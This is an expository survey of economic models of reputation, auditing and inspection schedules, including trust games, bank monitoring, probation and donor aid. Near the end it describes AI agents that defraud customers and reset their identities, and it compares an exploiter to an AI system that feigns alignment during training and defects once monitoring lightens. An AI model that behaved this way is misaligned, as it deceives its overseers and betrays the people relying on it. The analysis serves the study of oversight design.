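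More precise reports don't always help this investor. If she can withdraw at short notice, very precise reports would quickly expose an unviable startup. The startup therefore imitates a viable one almost all the time, and she ends up no better off than if she had no reports. Ekmekci and colleagues find the same result when both sides are extremely patient. The startup has a strong incentive to hide bad news because the investor cannot promise to ignore it.

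### When the evidence is noisy

In the trust game, a single betrayal reveals an opportunist, but most principals have less conclusive evidence. If careful analysts make a serious error in 2% of their reports and analysts who skip the source check do so in 8%, one error is only weak evidence that an analyst skips the check.

Noise also makes a good reputation easier to abuse, because the better the analyst's reputation, the less he risks by skipping the check. Suppose the manager expects an opportunist to skip it every time. If she thinks her analyst is equally likely to be committed or an opportunist, one fault cuts his reputation from 50% to 20%. If she is 99% sure he is committed, one fault cuts it only to 96%.

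Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, prove that the reputation cannot last under these conditions. An agent whom others observe imperfectly cannot indefinitely keep a reputation for behaviour he would abandon once everybody knew his type. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, lay out the steps of the proof, which works by contradiction. Suppose the manager never became sure that her analyst was an opportunist. With an endless supply of reports, she could tell the two types apart if they behaved differently, so she must have come to believe that they behave alike. She would then treat him as committed whatever the next few reports looked like. Sooner or later he would realise this and start skipping the check, because the next few faults would not change how she treated him. The two types would then behave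 differently, which contradicts what she had come to believe.

The theorem concerns the very long run, and a patient agent can do well for a long time before then. In Mailath and Samuelson's example, a firm chooses between high and low effort while customers choose between a customised product and a standard one. Customers want the customised product only if they think high effort is at least 50% likely. The firm earns 2 per period from high effort and customised sales, and 1 from low effort and standard sales. It is tempted to sell customised products with low effort, which would earn it 3.

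If customers could see effort perfectly, the firm could build a reputation quickly. Each time they think high effort is less likely than not and the firm works hard anyway, the probability they assign to its being committed to high effort at least doubles. Starting from 1%, six such surprises raise that probability above 50%. With noisy evidence, building a reputation takes longer and the reputation eventually fades. In one of the survey's examples, a patient firm can expect an average payoff above 1.75, compared with 1 if customers knew its type from the start. Yet the firm almost certainly ends up exerting low effort permanently, with customers buying only the standard product.

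Mailath and Samuelson give two reasons to care about a decline so distant that the firm itself gives it little weight. An outsider often cannot tell how old a relationship is, and a social planner would care about the customers who arrive late. The manager may herself arrive late, if she inherits an analyst whom her predecessors have trusted for fifteen years.

The theorem also assumes that evidence keeps arriving, so it does not cover a manager who has stopped reading.

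### Firms that may have changed hands

In the games so far, an opportunist wants to pass for someone better. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (2001), Mailath and Samuelson instead study a competent firm that wants customers to distinguish it from an inept one. An inept firm can only make a low effort, while a competent firm can choose its effort and works hard to set itself apart. It may not choose the most efficient level, and in an earlier working paper on the same idea, *Your reputation is who you're not, not who you'd like to be* (1998), it sometimes doesn't.

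The survey gives a simplified version of the 2001 model. Suppose a customer has a 90% chance of a good outcome if the firm works hard and a 50% chance otherwise, and pays a price equal to the chance of a good outcome he expects. If customers think the firm is equally likely to be competent or inept, and expect competent firms to work hard, the next price will be about 0.19 higher after a good outcome than after a bad one. When customers are 99% sure the firm is competent, the difference is 0.017, and at 99.9% it is less than 0.002. Once customers are convinced that a firm is competent, it gains almost nothing by showing them again. It stops working hard for much the same reason as a worker in Holmström's model, where the market eventually knows the worker's ability.

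Hard work can continue if customers always suspect that the firm has changed hands. Suppose there is a 5% chance each period that a new owner takes over without customers noticing, and that half of new owners are inept. The firm's reputation then never rises above about 95%, however many good outcomes the firm produces. At that level, the next price is still 0.07 higher after a good outcome than after a bad one. If the cost of hard work is low enough, there is an equilibrium in which a competent firm always works hard. Mailath and Samuelson call it seemingly paradoxical that a firm can benefit from customers who constantly fear it might go bad.

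This result depends on the assumption that customers' beliefs about the firm's type are the only thing that affects prices. If customers could act together, they could pay a low price for several periods after each bad outcome, and that threat would keep the firm working even if everybody knew it was competent. Mailath and Samuelson rule this out because each customer usually sees only his own experience. That reasoning fits a restaurant better than an analyst with a single manager. The manager sees every fault that comes to light, and could in principle respond to each one by reading everything the analyst writes for the next month.

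The possibility of a change of owner doesn't always keep a firm honest. In Phelan's 2006 model, which the survey adapts to the same customers, customers see effort perfectly but can't see when a committed firm and an opportunist replace each other. As long as the firm's reputation is below 50%, customers face an even chance of low effort, however good its record. An opportunist works hard half the time when its reputation is close to zero, a third of the time at 25% and never at 50%. As in the table of accounts, opportunists become rarer as reputation rises, but each is more likely to shirk, so the overall risk stays the same. A firm that shirks loses its reputation at once and has to rebuild it slowly.

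### Principals with short memories

A principal may also fail to learn an agent's type because she sees too little of the record. Mailath and Samuelson illustrate this with a special case of a 2011 model by Liu, in which each new customer sees only what the firm did in the previous period. The customer cannot tell a firm that has behaved well for a hundred periods from one that behaved well for the first time in the last period.

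If at least half of all firms are committed and an opportunist is reasonably patient, the opportunist falls into a cycle. After a period of high effort, the next customer buys the customised product, and the opportunist profits by making a low effort. After a period of low effort, the next customer knows the firm is an opportunist. The opportunist then works hard with probability one-half, which is enough to keep some customers willing to buy the customised product. Once it has worked hard, it can cheat again. A full cycle takes three periods on average, and the opportunist works hard in only one of them. The customers it cheats are the ones who see a good last result, and they buy because a committed firm would have produced the same result.

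When customers have a longer memory, the cycle of rebuilding and exploiting a reputation slows but doesn't end. In a related model by Liu and Skrzypacz, customers see the last *K* periods. The opportunist rebuilds its reputation until all the periods they can see show good quality, then immediately delivers the worst quality it can. A customer who knows she is dealing with an opportunist therefore has the most reason to worry when its visible record is spotless.

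Restricting what customers see can also help them. In another 2011 model that the survey describes, Ekmekci puts a ratings agency between the firm and its customers. The agency sees all the noisy evidence but publishes only one of a few ratings. Customers never learn enough to identify an opportunistic firm, so its reputation never fades in the way Cripps and colleagues describe. The firm exerts high effort whenever its rating is good, because a low rating would send customers to the standard product for a while.

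Some principals see the whole record but misread it. Jehiel and Samuelson (2012), as the survey reports them, study customers who assume that every firm, even an opportunist, works hard with some fixed probability. These customers count good and bad results, much as a manager does when she applies the rule of succession. A patient opportunist builds up good results until customers trust it. It can then go on indefinitely, cheating whenever its record can absorb another bad result and working hard whenever one more would lose the customers' trust. Their estimate of how often the firm works hard is correct on average, but they miss that it decides when to work hard by looking at the same count.

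### Agents that can start again

All of these games assume that an agent who cheats keeps his identity and bears the consequences. An analyst who betrays his manager can move to another city, but his degree, his references and perhaps a lawsuit will follow him. Software agents that sell services online may have much less tying them to one identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which an AI agent can cheat its customers, abandon its identity and return under a new one.

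In this model, an agent's reputation consists of its average rating and the depth of the record behind that rating. A better rating and a deeper record both bring the agent more business. Each period, the agent either stays honest and collects a fee, or takes part of the money customers have entrusted to it and starts again with a damaged reputation. A good reputation therefore gives the agent more future business to lose by taking the money, but also more money to take.

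With the paper's baseline figures, the fee is 6% of the money that passes through the agent, and an agent that cheats can keep 70%. Suppose reputations change very slowly and the agent's discount factor is 0.9. Permanent honesty is then worth 60% of one period's volume, less than the 70% the agent can steal today. The cost of starting again discourages cheating, but it is fixed, so it deters only small agents. By the paper's formula, only agents with more than about 45% of the largest possible volume cheat, so the ones that steal are those with the best records. With a discount factor of 0.95, honesty is worth 120% of one period's volume, and no agent gains by cheating.

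The market can shift this balance by requiring each agent to deposit a stake that it forfeits if it cheats. In the same example, if tying up money costs the agent 3% of the stake per period, a stake of about 8% of the volume it handles is enough to keep even the largest agent honest. But Gatta and colleagues find that a larger stake makes honest agents put less effort into quality, because it makes additional business less profitable for them.

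The study also compares cheating when a caught agent keeps its old identity with a worse rating and when it has to start again from nothing. In the numerical solutions, agents generally cheat less when they would have to start again. An agent that keeps its identity also keeps the depth of its record, which continues to bring in customers. The study uses theory and computation, with no data from actual markets, so it cannot show how patient such agents are or how much they could steal, and the thresholds above are sensitive to both.

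The paper's main application is to blockchain markets that use ERC-8004, a proposed Ethereum standard that gives each agent a public identity and lets customers attach feedback to it. The standard records the address that controls the agent but does not tie that address to a verified person or company. Gatta and colleagues focus on agents that shed a bad record. A good record can raise the opposite problem. In *Who Wants a Good Reputation?*, competent and inept newcomers compete to inherit the reputation of a firm that leaves the market. Similarly, a customer can verify every entry in an agent's long, spotless history without knowing who controls the agent today.

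## Models in which the best policy is to monitor a proven agent less

In the trust game, the manager learns for free what the analyst did with each account. Most principals have to pay to monitor an agent and can choose how much to monitor. In several models with this choice, the principal's best policy is to monitor less as the agent's record grows. There are two reasons for this.

The principal can have two reasons to check a proven analyst less. His clean record improves her beliefs about him, so a check is less likely to find anything. The job has also become worth more to him, so a smaller chance of detection keeps him honest. This second reason can hold even if she has learned nothing about him, and in some models the lighter checking is part of what makes the job worth keeping.

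### Bank loans and bonds

Both reasons apply in credit markets. A bank checks what a company does with its loan, while investors who buy the company's bonds rely on its public record. In *Monitoring and Reputation*, Diamond (1991) asks which companies borrow from banks and which issue bonds. Some companies in the model have only a safe project each year, some have only a risky one that loses money on average, and some, the opportunists, can choose between the two. Lenders cannot tell the three kinds apart. They see only whether a company has always repaid and whether a bank has ever caught it choosing the risky project.

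Suppose a company borrows 100, which its lenders could have turned into 105 elsewhere. The safe project pays 120. The risky project has a 60% chance of paying 160 and otherwise pays nothing, for an average of 96. An opportunistic company with no future to consider would choose the risky project, because its lenders bear the loss if the project fails. Even if the company owed only 105, the safe project would leave it with 15, while the risky one would leave it with 55 if it succeeded, or 33 on average.

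But a company that defaults can never borrow again, because only companies that gamble default. An opportunist that gambles therefore risks its future profits, which are larger if its credit rating is better, since lenders charge more when they fear a default. The table shows what each choice is worth to an opportunist, including future profits, if it owes the same amount every year, plays safe in later years and has a discount factor of 0.9. A monitoring bank catches half of all gambles before it lends, and a company it catches never borrows again.

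| Owed on a loan of 100 | Safe project | Gamble, unmonitored | Gamble, monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 100 | 84 | 42 |
| 116 | 40 | 48 | 24 |
| 119 | 10 | 30 | 15 |

A company with a good rating owes 110 and doesn't gamble, even when nobody monitors it. A company that owes 116 has less to lose, and it gambles unless a bank monitors it. A company that owes 119 has so little to lose that it gambles even when monitored. The bank can then only screen, by catching some of the companies that gamble and refusing them loans.

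Screening is worth less to a lender than deterrence. When monitoring deters an opportunistic borrower that owes 116, the expected repayment rises from about 70 to 116, a gain of 46. When monitoring only screens an opportunistic borrower that owes 119, the bank has an even chance of turning it down and investing the money for a return of 105, instead of lending it for an expected 71. The expected gain is about 17. If monitoring is expensive, the lowest-rated companies may therefore get no credit at all. Companies with middling ratings depend on banks, and those with the best ratings sell their debt directly to investors.

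A typical company passes through these stages as it ages. Each year some of the companies that have only risky projects default and drop out, so a company that has always repaid gets a better rating and cheaper credit. Its future profits become worth more, and eventually it can do without the bank. Its record does not show that it is safe by nature, because opportunists deterred by monitoring repay as reliably as safe companies do. As the risky companies drop out, the chance that a company with a perfect record is an opportunist rises. Lenders stop monitoring it because its good rating has made honesty profitable.

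The same company can need monitoring again even if it has done nothing wrong. If lenders can earn 110 elsewhere instead of 105, the company that owed 110 now owes about 115. Playing safe is then worth 50 to an opportunist and gambling is worth 54, so the company needs a bank to monitor it again. Poor business prospects have the same effect. Diamond therefore expects banks to gain safer customers when interest rates are high, which would make the average rate on new loans rise by less than the market rate. An outsider might think the banks were slow to adjust their rates, or had panicked and switched to safer borrowers.

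Monitoring can also fail to deter opportunism if it is so cheap and accurate that a bank would lend even to a known opportunist as long as it could keep monitoring, because a company then loses little when it is caught. In the main version of the model, exposure ends a company's credit. That version also assumes that the lender can commit to monitoring before the company chooses its project, and that the company sees this commitment.

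### Why a good worker may still need probation

Bhaskar (2025), in *Dynamic Screening and the Dual Roles of Monitoring*, studies how learning a worker's type and keeping him working interfere with each other when neither side can commit in advance and effort is harder for some workers than for others. The employer first screens out the low types by giving them a reason to shirk and then monitoring. Once only good workers remain, the optimal contract starts with a probation period in which the employer monitors them more than is needed to keep them working.

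The extra monitoring is aimed at poor workers who should already be gone. Suppose a job pays 2 a month, and effort costs a good worker 1 and a poor worker 3. The employer checks everyone in the first month. A poor worker who shirks that month collects 2 and then loses the job. If he works hard instead, he loses 1 that month but can then shirk until a check exposes him. If the employer checks him in one month out of ten, he lasts ten more months on average and collects 20, so imitating a good worker earns him an average of 19 rather than 2.

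The employer could now add two years of probation with a check in three months out of four. If the worker starts shirking after the first month, he can expect to collect less than 3 before the employer catches him, which doesn't make up for the month of effort. If he works through the whole probation, he loses 1 every month for two years. Either way, he does better to shirk at the start and leave. A good worker would behave well with far fewer checks, because he minds effort less and wants to keep the job.

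Monitoring declines as the worker's record improves. The employer monitors good workers partly to make the job unattractive to low types who might pose as good workers. Learning about the worker's type cannot explain the decline, because screening has already removed the low types.

Monitoring can also be so strict that the principal learns nothing from it. In *Dynamic Test Design*, a test is informative only if a bad agent on probation chooses not to imitate a good one. If imitation lowers his payoff by 1 a month and he would lose 5 by being dismissed, he imitates whenever the test would catch shirking at a rate above 0.2 a month, and he passes every test. As the months pass without a failure, his prospects improve, so he has more to lose from dismissal. Once he would lose 10, the highest useful rate is 0.1. A principal who is looking for failures therefore has to weaken her tests over time,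 although one who could commit in advance would keep them constant.

In *How Often Should You Open the Door?*, Ichino and Muehlheusser similarly warn that a principal who watches a new partner too closely loses the chance to learn how he behaves unwatched before it becomes harder to part with him.

### A lighter workload as a reward

Lighter monitoring can be optimal even when there is nothing lasting to learn about the agent. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Trust with Evidence*, gives the example of a visa officer. The officer can find out whether an applicant qualifies only by reading the file carefully, which takes effort. The immigration authority can audit a file to see whether he did the work and what he found. It pays a fixed wage, so it can influence him only through audits, dismissal and the amount of work it gives him.

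The officer in this model has no hidden type, and the applications are independent, so passing an audit is no evidence of how he will handle the next application. Ahmadzadeh defines trust as the probability that the authority does not audit, and finds that trust still grows when an audit confirms that the officer has complied.

Take an officer who has no preference between granting and refusing visas. Reading a file costs him 1, and if he skips it, an audit will cost him his job. He reads the file if

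*vδU* ≥ 1,

where *v* is the probability of an audit, *δ* is his discount factor and *U* is what the job will be worth to him after he passes one. The more the job will be worth, the fewer audits the authority needs.

Suppose he earns 2 per period and *δ* is 0.9. If he has to read every file forever, the job's value to him, *U*, is 10, and the authority must audit 11.1% of his files. If it promises that after his next passed audit he can keep his wage and never work again, *U* rises to 20 and the audit rate falls to 5.6%. The promise also makes the job more valuable to him before he passes that audit, so the authority can audit less at each earlier step too.

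| Passed audits needed before he can stop working | Value of the job now | Audit rate |
|---|---|---|
| He never can | 10.0 | 11.1% |
| 5 | 10.2 | 10.8% |
| 4 | 10.3 | 10.4% |
| 3 | 10.7 | 9.7% |
| 2 | 11.4 | 8.3% |
| 1 | 13.3 | 5.6% |

Ahmadzadeh calls this build-up of savings snowballing. The authority bears the loss from the officer's idleness only once, at the end, but saves on audits at every step towards it. The more steps there are, the larger the total saving is relative to that loss.

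Suppose a correct decision is worth 3 to the authority, and an officer who doesn't read the files is right half the time. Once he stops working, the authority gets 1.5 per period for a wage of 2. If an audit costs 3, promising him this after five passed audits raises the authority's discounted payoff from 6.67 to 6.75. If an audit costs only 0.5, the promise raises the payoff only if he must first pass at least 27 audits. Ahmadzadeh proves that a long enough wait always makes the promise profitable, however cheap the audits are and however much the authority loses from shirking. But the net gain shrinks towards zero as the wait grows, and even when an audit costs 3 and the wait is five audits, it is only about 1%.

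The officer therefore earns the right to shirk later by working now, and the authority knows this. The authority's policy could have been the best available when it started, even if the officer later makes poor decisions and is hardly ever audited. Someone who saw only that later period might well call the authority complacent.

### What happens when the authority cannot commit

An authority that cannot commit to its promises would never keep the one in the table. Once the officer stops working, the authority loses 0.5 per period by employing him, so it would rather dismiss him. The officer can foresee this, so the promise would give him no reason to work before then.

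Without commitment, the authority can still credibly promise the trusted officer a reduced workload, but not retirement. He must work often enough that the authority does at least as well by keeping him as by firing him, so it tolerates some shirking but never permanent shirking. With commitment, it would always retire him with positive probability.

The authority also has to be willing to carry out audits that it expects the officer to pass. The manager in the inspection game had the same difficulty, since she preferred each morning not to read. In this model, a random draw that both sides can see decides when an audit is due, so the officer notices if the authority skips one. He would then stop working, and the authority would fire him. The authority therefore carries out the audit as long as the future relationship is worth more to it than the audit costs.

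Trust can fall as well as rise if the officer prefers one decision. Suppose he likes to refuse visas. The authority audits refusals more often than approvals, and at higher levels of trust it may audit only refusals. An approval then raises trust, and an unaudited refusal lowers it. If his expected enjoyment of the justified refusals outweighs the effort of reading the files, the authority is certain to fire him eventually, even though he has done everything right. If the effort outweighs the enjoyment, the authority never fires him.

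The growth of trust in this model depends heavily on the fixed wage. When Ahmadzadeh lets the principal pay bonuses, the principal no longer needs to reward the agent with a lighter workload, because money is a more efficient reward. The principal's best policy then stays the same from one period to the next, and a long record of passed audits does not reduce future audits.

### Rarer but more precise checks

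In the models so far, an audit always reveals the truth. In *Dynamic Monitoring Design* (Wong 2022), the principal chooses how reliable her evidence is as well as how often she gets it. A medical board, for example, could act on a single strong sign of malpractice or wait for many weak ones. More precise evidence costs more. The principal pays a fixed wage, commits in advance to a plan for monitoring and dismissal, and in the main version must keep the agent working for as long as she employs him. The agent again has no hidden type.

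The principal's best plan is to look only for signs of shirking and to dismiss the agent at the first one. Because the evidence is imperfect, she may dismiss an agent who was working hard. The longer he is employed, the rarer and more reliable these signs become.

An agent who works sets off alarms at a yearly rate of *λ*, and one who shirks sets them off *L* times as often. Shirking therefore adds *λ*(*L* − 1) to his yearly risk of dismissal. For the plan to keep him working at the lowest cost, this added risk times the value of his job must equal what he would save by shirking.

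If effort costs him 1 a year and the job is worth 5 to him, the added risk has to be 0.2. The principal could achieve this with false alarms at a rate of 0.2 a year, if shirking would double that rate. If the job is worth 20, the added risk need only be 0.05. False alarms at a rate of 0.005 a year are then enough, provided that shirking makes an alarm 11 times as likely. (Wong's model determines the best combination at each stage, which depends on the cost of evidence, but it moves in this direction.)

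The principal chooses to make the job more valuable over time. She could improve on constant monitoring by making alarms slightly more frequent now and promising fewer later to an agent who survives. A small move away from the cheapest mix of frequency and precision costs her almost nothing today, and it saves her more on monitoring later because the agent who survives has more to lose. In the optimal plan, alarms become rare so quickly that some agents are never dismissed.

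In Wong's model, the cost of monitoring eventually rises even though checks are rare, because the rare checks have to be very precise. Fewer checks therefore do not necessarily mean less spending on monitoring. A manager might, for example, read only one report a year but spend a week tracing every figure in it.

Wong points to a 1981 study by Jacob Mincer and Boyan Jovanovic, which found that workers become less likely to lose or leave their jobs the longer they have held them. This finding fits the model, but it also fits theories in which employers and workers gradually learn whether they suit each other, so turnover data of this kind cannot show which explanation is correct.

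In an extension, the principal no longer has to keep the agent working at all times, so she can again reward him by letting him shirk. She sets a trial period of fixed length, and in one version, an agent who completes it without an alarm receives tenure, which can mean that he never has to work again. As with the retired visa officer, the principal must be able to commit to this plan.

### When the reason for checking less disappears

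The two reasons for checking less can produce the same decline in monitoring, but they call for different responses when circumstances change. Suppose the manager's analyst secretly accepts a job elsewhere and will leave in a month. His departure changes little if she cut back her reading because his record convinced her that he is careful by nature. But if she cut back because he had a valuable job to protect, that incentive is gone and she ought to read everything he writes, though she couldn't learn this from his record. Higher interest rates likewise weaken the incentive of Diamond's companies to protect their reputations, while their records stay as clean as before.

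The difference also matters if she wants to check more as a precaution. Under the first reason, she wastes some time on reports that are probably sound, but under the second she may break the promise that kept him working. A new manager who takes over the analyst can rely on the evidence in his file, but he will have the same incentives only if he expects her to honour the old arrangement.

In all of these models, a single failure does the principal only limited harm, such as an unpaid loan, a wrong visa decision or revenue lost while the agent shirks. The principal can therefore accept some failures in return for spending less on monitoring.

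### Trust as a habit

The principals above work out their best policy in advance. Evolutionary models instead track which simple rules spread when people copy whoever is doing well. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, introduced the trusting rule that Perret and colleagues later took up. A player following this rule switches from constant to occasional checking once a partner has cooperated enough. Such players compete with the exploiters who defect as soon as they are trusted, and with players who always cooperate, always defect, or play tit-for-tat, which means checking every round and copying the partner's last move.

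In the standard version of the game, mutual cooperation gives each player 1 per round, and a player who defects against a cooperator gains 2 while the cooperator loses 1. Each check deducts 0.25 from the checker's payoff. After three cooperative rounds, the trusting player starts checking only a quarter of the time. When checks carry no deduction, trusting players and tit-for-tat both do well. As the deduction rises, tit-for-tat soon declines, and the trusting rule is the most common up to a deduction of about 0.3. Above that, players who always defect take over.

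Han and colleagues then scale the payoffs to represent dealings of different importance, while keeping the cost of a check the same. In interactions of about 20 rounds, the trusting rule does best at intermediate importance. When the payoffs are a tenth of the standard ones, cooperation isn't worth the cost of checking, and most players always defect. When they are a thousand times larger, the exploiters dominate and trusting players almost vanish. Han and colleagues explain that one betrayal is then worth so much that a short relationship cannot make up for it. In longer interactions, the gains from cooperation can outweigh the early losses, and the trusting rule remains the most common even at high stakes.

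The best checking rate is also intermediate. A trusting player who checks too often loses payoff to checking much as tit-for-tat does, and one who checks too rarely can be exploited for a long time before noticing. If checks reduce payoffs only slightly and trusting players hardly ever make them, there is less cooperation than there would be without any trusting players.

Perret and colleagues find that trust can also protect cooperation from accidental defections, a benefit separate from saving the effort of checking. After one accidental defection, two tit-for-tat players can retaliate against each other for many rounds. A trusting player often misses the defection and keeps cooperating. In the prisoner's dilemma, where the temptation to defect is strong, trust helps cooperation most when players err in 2% to 3% of rounds. In coordination games, where a player does best to match a cooperative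 partner, trust does little for cooperation unless players make such errors. When players made errors, cutting the checking rate from 25% to 4% increased cooperation in the milder games but reduced it in the prisoner's dilemma.

Han and colleagues expect people to rely on such shortcuts more with chatbots and virtual assistants than with other people, because a machine's actions are harder to verify. Perret and colleagues compare the exploiter to an AI system that appears to share its developers' goals during training but pursues different goals once the developers stop watching closely.

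Both studies fix the trust threshold and the checking rate in advance. In Han's study, a trusting player therefore checks no more often in the most important game than in the least important one, even though the payoffs are ten thousand times larger and a check still costs 0.25.

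## Models in which monitoring does not steadily fall

When the best policy is to check less over time, it is because the principal has gained something that lasts. Ninety-eight clean reports remain evidence about the same fault rate, and an agent whose job has become worth keeping still has a reason to keep it. If those gains can fade, the principal may do best to inspect at a constant rate forever, or to alternate between periods with and without inspection.

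### Quality that drifts

*Reputation for Quality* (Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn, 2013) treats reputation as a belief about current quality, and several inspection models borrow its account of how quality changes. Suppose a factory's quality depends on its foreman, and foremen leave about once a year, at unpredictable times. The replacement, who stays until the next vacancy, is good if the factory has kept up its recruiting and training and bad if it has not.

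A regulator must inspect to learn whether the foreman is good. Varas and colleagues use this process, but assume that even a factory doing its best sometimes ends up with a bad foreman. If a factory always does its best, and this produces a good foreman 90% of the time, the chance that the foreman is good *t* years after an inspection is 0.9 + 0.1e⁻ᵗ if the factory passed and 0.9 − 0.9e⁻ᵗ if it failed.

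| Time since the inspection | Chance of a good foreman if the factory passed | Chance if it failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 6 months | 96% | 35% |
| 1 year | 94% | 57% |
| 3 years | 90% | 86% |

The gap between the two columns is e⁻ᵗ, the probability that the foreman the inspector met is still there. After three years that probability is 5%, so it hardly matters whether the factory passed. A regulator has the same estimate just after a factory's hundredth pass in a row as just after its first, because in both cases the regulator knows only that the present foreman is good.

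### Fixed dates and surprise visits

Suppose first that the factory needs no encouragement, and the regulator inspects only because the information is useful, perhaps for steering customers towards better factories. Just after an inspection she knows the factory's quality, so inspecting again would tell her nothing. Her uncertainty then grows, quickly at first and later more slowly. Varas and colleagues prove that she should wait to inspect until the information is worth the cost. The wait can depend on the last result, but the schedule is otherwise fixed and continues indefinitely.

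Now suppose that information has no direct use to her and she inspects only to keep the factory trying. She publishes the results, and the factory earns an income equal to the chance that its foreman is good, so certainty of a good foreman would bring it 1 a year. Recruiting and training carefully enough to cover every vacancy would cost *k* a year. Effort today pays only if a vacancy comes up today and the good foreman it produces is still there at the next inspection. The factory therefore discounts a distant inspection twice, at the interest rate *r* and at the rate *λ* at which foremen leave. It keeps trying if, at every moment, the expected value of

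e^(−(*r* + *λ*)*T*) is at least *k*(*r* + *λ*)/*λ*,

where *T* is the time until the next inspection.

With *r* at 0.1, *λ* at 1 and *k* at 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.55. If the regulator inspects on fixed dates, they can be at most 6.5 months apart, so she needs at least 1.84 inspections a year. If she inspects at random, with the same chance every day, an average of 1.34 a year is enough. Fixed dates require more inspections because the factory's incentive grows as the next one approaches. It is just strong enough the day after an inspection and nearly twice as strong as necessary the day before the next. Under random inspections, the expected wait is always the same, so the incentive is always just sufficient. Varas and colleagues prove that no other policy that keeps the factory trying costs less. The rate stays at 1.34 a year however many inspections the factory has passed.

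When both purposes matter, the best policy can combine the two. In one of their numerical examples, which has the same discounting, drift and effort cost but measures quality on a continuous scale, each firm gets about two months free of inspections. By their formula, the regulator then inspects just under a quarter of the firms on a set date and moves the rest to a list from which she picks at random, at 1.34 inspections per firm a year. If inspections are cheap enough, the regulator wants information so often that her fixed timetable already keeps the factory trying, but if they are expensive enough, she has to randomise.

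Some evidence from outside the theory supports the deterrent effect. Varas and colleagues cite a natural experiment in which companies that American safety regulators inspected at random had 9.4% fewer injuries than uninspected ones. They also discuss English schools, where inspectors visited outstanding schools every five years and inadequate ones every two. Their model can produce such a gap if information about weak schools is worth more, but the longer interval responds to the latest result and doesn't keep growing with each success. They also suggest an explanation outside the model, that schools work to avoid inspections because they are a burden. That would make the light schedule a reward, like the visa officer's lighter workload.

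The constant rate depends on the regulator having no other source of news. In an extension where bad factories are more likely to generate complaints, she inspects factories with good reputations less often. The reason goes back to a result in the 2010 working paper by Board and Meyer-ter-Vehn. When a market learns from bad news, such as an accident, a firm's incentive to invest rises with its reputation, because a respected firm has more to lose. When it learns from good news, such as a prize, the incentive falls, because a respected firm gains little from another prize. A principal can therefore monitor a proven agent less if she would hear about failures anyway, but not if she would hear only about successes.

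### Preventing breakdowns and producing breakthroughs

Whether surprise inspections are the cheaper deterrent depends largely on whether shirking shortens or lengthens the agent's job. Suppose now that each inspection reveals any shirking since the last one, that the principal ends the job if she finds any, and that she can commit to an inspection schedule.

For example, an engineer might earn 3 a year for looking after a plant, with careful work costing him 2. If he neglects the plant, it breaks down about once in ten years, which also ends his job. With an interest rate of 10%, careful work for ever is worth 10 to him. To make neglect no more attractive, the principal has to inspect every 5.5 years if the dates are fixed, but only every ten years on average if they are random. A careless engineer isn't much deterred by an inspection five and a half years away, because there is a 42% chance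 that the plant will have broken down by then anyway, whereas a random inspection could come soon.

A researcher working towards a discovery has the opposite incentive. Suppose she earns 1 a year until the project succeeds, does not mind the work, and would succeed after a year on average if she worked honestly. She can keep her salary by stalling. Inspections every 11.4 months would prevent this, as would inspections at random times, averaging one a year. A researcher who stalls is certain to still be there on the first fixed date, but an honest one has a 61% chance of finishing before it, in which case the inspection never takes place. The principal therefore makes 0.63 inspections per project on average with fixed dates and 1 with random ones.

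In general, if an inspection always uncovers past shirking, the principal should inspect at random when careful work mainly prevents breakdowns and at regular intervals when it mainly produces breakthroughs. If evidence of shirking builds up slowly, an inspection soon after a clean one is unlikely to find anything new, which favours spacing inspections out even when the work mainly prevents breakdowns. The schedule does not relax in either case as the agent's record grows, because an agent who has just passed an inspection could start shirking immediately, leaving the principal with the same problem she faced on the first day.

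### How trust runs down and recovers

These schedules all require the principal to commit to them, because if she expects the engineer to pass, she would rather save the cost of inspecting him. Achim and Knoepfle study the case where she cannot commit and inspects only if she wants to know the result.

Take a donor country that funds a government's health programme. The programme's quality depends on the official who runs it, and officials change at rate *λ*, as the foremen did. If the government is making a full effort to appoint honest people when a post falls vacant, it always gets one. If it is making none, it never does. Let *p* be the donor's trust, the probability she gives to the current official being honest, and let *η* be the effort she expects of the government, between 0 and 1. Between inspections, trust follows

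d*p*/d*t* = *λ*(*η* − *p*).

Trust therefore moves towards whatever effort the donor expects. With no effort, it decays from 100% as e^(−*λt*), although nothing has visibly gone wrong.

Suppose that officials change once a year on average. An honest official is worth 1 a year to the donor and a corrupt one costs her 1, but she discovers these gains and losses much too late to learn from them. She then funds the programme whenever her trust is above 50%. An inspection costs 0.05, and she discounts at 10% a year. In the equilibrium that Achim and Knoepfle study most closely, these figures imply that she inspects only when her trust is between 45% and 76%. Above that range she funds the programme without inspecting, which they call blind trust. Below it she neither funds nor inspects, which they call blind distrust.

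The table shows how her trust changes after the government passes an inspection if there is no further inspection. The second column shows what would happen if the government never made an effort again.

| Months since passing | Trust with no effort at all | Trust in equilibrium | Government's effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 92% | 92% | 0 |
| 2 | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| 3 | 78% | 78% | 0 |
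| 6 | 61% | 66% | 0.41 |
| 12 | 37% | 61% | 0.59 |

For the first 3.3 months the government does nothing, because it knows that no inspection is coming yet and that an honest official appointed now may well have left before the next one. If it did make an effort, it would want to make even more as the inspection drew closer. Trust would then rise instead of falling towards the level at which the donor inspects, so the inspection that justified the effort would never come.

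Once trust falls to 76%, the donor begins to inspect at random, for the same reason as in the one-period inspection game. As trust declines, the government raises its effort just enough to keep her indifferent about inspecting, while her inspection rate stays constant. That rate depends on how much the government values the money and how burdensome it finds the effort. If the rate is one inspection a year, the government passes about 63% of the time and the cycle starts again.

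After a failed inspection, trust falls to zero and funding stops. The government then makes a full effort, because only passing an inspection can restore funding. Trust recovers as 1 − e^(−*λt*) and reaches 45% after 7.1 months, when the donor inspects with certainty. This inspection need not be a surprise, since both sides want it. The government has a 45% chance of passing and must start again if it fails, so it goes without funding for 16 months on average.

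So the donor's inspections stop and restart for as long as the relationship lasts. Unlike the customers in Liu's model, she remembers every inspection, and her own checking cycles along with the agent's conduct. Achim and Knoepfle see this pattern in foreign aid to Pakistan and Kenya, where rising corruption led donors to freeze funds, governments responded with reforms, and donors resumed the aid. They also note that the American workplace safety agency leaves at least two years between inspections of the same site.

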